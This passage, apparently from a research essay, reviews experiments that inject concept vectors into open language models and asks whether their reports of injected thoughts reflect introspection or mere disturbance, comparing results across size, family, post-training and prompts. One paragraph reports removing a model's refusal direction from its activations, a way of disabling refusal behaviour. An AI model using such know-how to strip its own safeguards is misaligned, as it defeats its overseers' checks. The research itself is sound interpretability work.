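This explanation fits less well with tests that ask where the injection was, though one experiment nearly reconciles it with them. In the middle half of the model's layers, one of Godet's readers disabled attention for one of the five sentences, without injecting any concept, and then asked which sentence contained the injected thought. Qwen2.5-14B named the affected sentence 68.8% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 65.4%, where chance is 20%. When the reader disabled attention only in the middle third, the figures fell to 41.6% and 28.6%.

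The text was unchanged, so the models must have detected an internal difference, even though no thought had been injected. When asked about injected thoughts, they pointed to the sentence where processing had gone wrong. The larger model was only somewhat better than the smaller one at limiting that answer to real injections.

The reader also kept the injection but simply asked the models to pick a sentence. Qwen chose the injected one 28.2% of the time and Gemma 12%, compared with about 90% for both when the question mentioned an injected thought. A disturbance that affected answers regardless of the question would have raised both figures. The models evidently use the difference mainly when the question calls for it, which the simplest version of the disturbance view doesn't predict.

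It also doesn't predict that the direction of the vector matters. In Zou and colleagues' three small models, concept vectors helped the models find the injected position, but random vectors didn't. This may be only because concept vectors disturb the later layers more. Even so, a model whose answers depend on both the question and the kind of vector is already close to what Singh and colleagues call generic anomaly detection.

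Experiments have found "only disturbance" in large models too. Llama 3.1 70B couldn't reliably tell an injection from an odd prompt, and Qwen3-235B usually named apples regardless of which concept was injected. If "only disturbance" means that a model detects that something is off without identifying what or why, the phrase describes many of the larger open models about as well as the small ones.

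Smaller and larger models may still differ in what triggers a report. GLM-4 9B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B all reported random vectors more often than the main intervention in Ferrara's experiments, while Gemma 3 27B never reported one in 150 trials. Perhaps smaller models respond to the size of a disturbance, while larger ones respond only if it resembles a concept. The comparison is weak because the questions and injections differed, and the main intervention in the smaller models wasn't a concept vector. Running Gemma 3 27B's random-vector check on smaller Gemma models would be a fair test.

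In the broadest attempt to test such explanations, written for the research group Eleos AI and dated 4 December 2026, Shiller re-ran existing experiments on a wide range of models and measured how much of their apparent introspection other mechanisms could explain. He also examined whether models answer wrongly because they have learned that an AI has no mental states to report. He concludes that these factors generally undermine the case for introspection, though this depends partly on his stated assumption that current training shouldn't be expected to produce it.

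The interpretation of a weak result in a small model depends heavily on what one assumes about how models develop abilities such as introspection. If training is unlikely to produce introspection, a faint signal at 3 billion parameters is probably a side effect, and a stronger one at 27 billion may be too. If abilities usually develop gradually, the faint signal looks like an early stage. Because a faint signal fits both interpretations, finding it in more small models won't show which is correct.

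### What else changes with size

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in several other ways that affect detection, most obviously its family. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* states that Gemma 3 27B does best among models of similar size, citing Uzay Macar's 2025 code repository for running Lindsey's test on open models. Detection can therefore differ substantially between models of roughly the same size, so a comparison with only one or two models at each size will partly reflect differences between families.

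Post-training can move a model across an apparent threshold without changing its size. At an injection strength of 2, Gemma 3 27B detected and named 4.6% of concepts. After Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations associated with refusals, it detected and named 24.1%, an increase that might be mistaken for the effect of using a much larger model.

A commenter on *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says their group studied 12 models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and found a few attention heads that trigger refusal in response to harmful content. In related work, the group found that Yi 1.5 9B represents sensitive content internally but doesn't censor its answers, perhaps because post-training never linked that representation to censorship. If reports of injected thoughts depend on a similar link, it could be missing in models of any size.

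Changing the prompt can reverse which of two models is more accurate. On the plain prompt used by Kulveit and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was 20 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B. With the document on introspection, it was 51 points less accurate than Qwen. These models are almost the same size, so a difference between a small model and a large one on a single prompt could easily come from the prompt rather than from size. The team also injected at a strength of 2.5 in Llama and 10 in Qwen. Using the same strength for both would not have been fairer, because a strength that suits one model may be too weak or too strong for the other.

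Comparisons within a family remove some of these differences. The main ones for models without detection training are:

| Family | Sizes | Measure | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1B, 3B, 8B | Finding the injected sentence, best setting | Rises |
| Gemma 4 | 2B, 4B, 26B | Comparing strengths, best setting | Rises slightly |
| Qwen | 8B, 14B, 32B | Concepts out of 50 with a positive score in Sridharan's logit test | 18, 19, 0 |
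| Qwen3 | 8B, 32B | Labelling layer and strength from examples | Rises |
| OLMo | 7B, 32B | Labelling layer and strength from examples | Little difference |

The gains with size come from tasks in which the model is told that there was an injection or is given examples of how to describe it. In the only comparison that uses a plain yes/no question, the largest model does worst. Size may therefore help a model use information about a disturbance without making it more likely to report one it hasn't been told about. But unequal starting points distort the yes/no comparison most.

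The models within each of these families differ in more than size. The Llama 8B model comes from an earlier release than the 1B and 3B, and the two OLMo models are from different versions. Developers also tend to post-train small and large models differently, and rarely publish enough detail for anyone to correct for the difference.

A cleaner comparison could build on the preference training that Macar and colleagues gave OLMo. A researcher could take a series of base models trained on the same data, from 1 billion parameters upwards, and give each the same fine-tuning and preference pairs. They would choose the best layer and strength for each model on one set of concepts, then use another set to measure how far injection moves the logits on the detection question and on unrelated questions whose logits start at the same value. With family, post-training and prompt held constant, a signal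 that rose steadily from the smallest model would support the gradual view, while one that stayed at zero up to some size and then appeared would be evidence of a real threshold.
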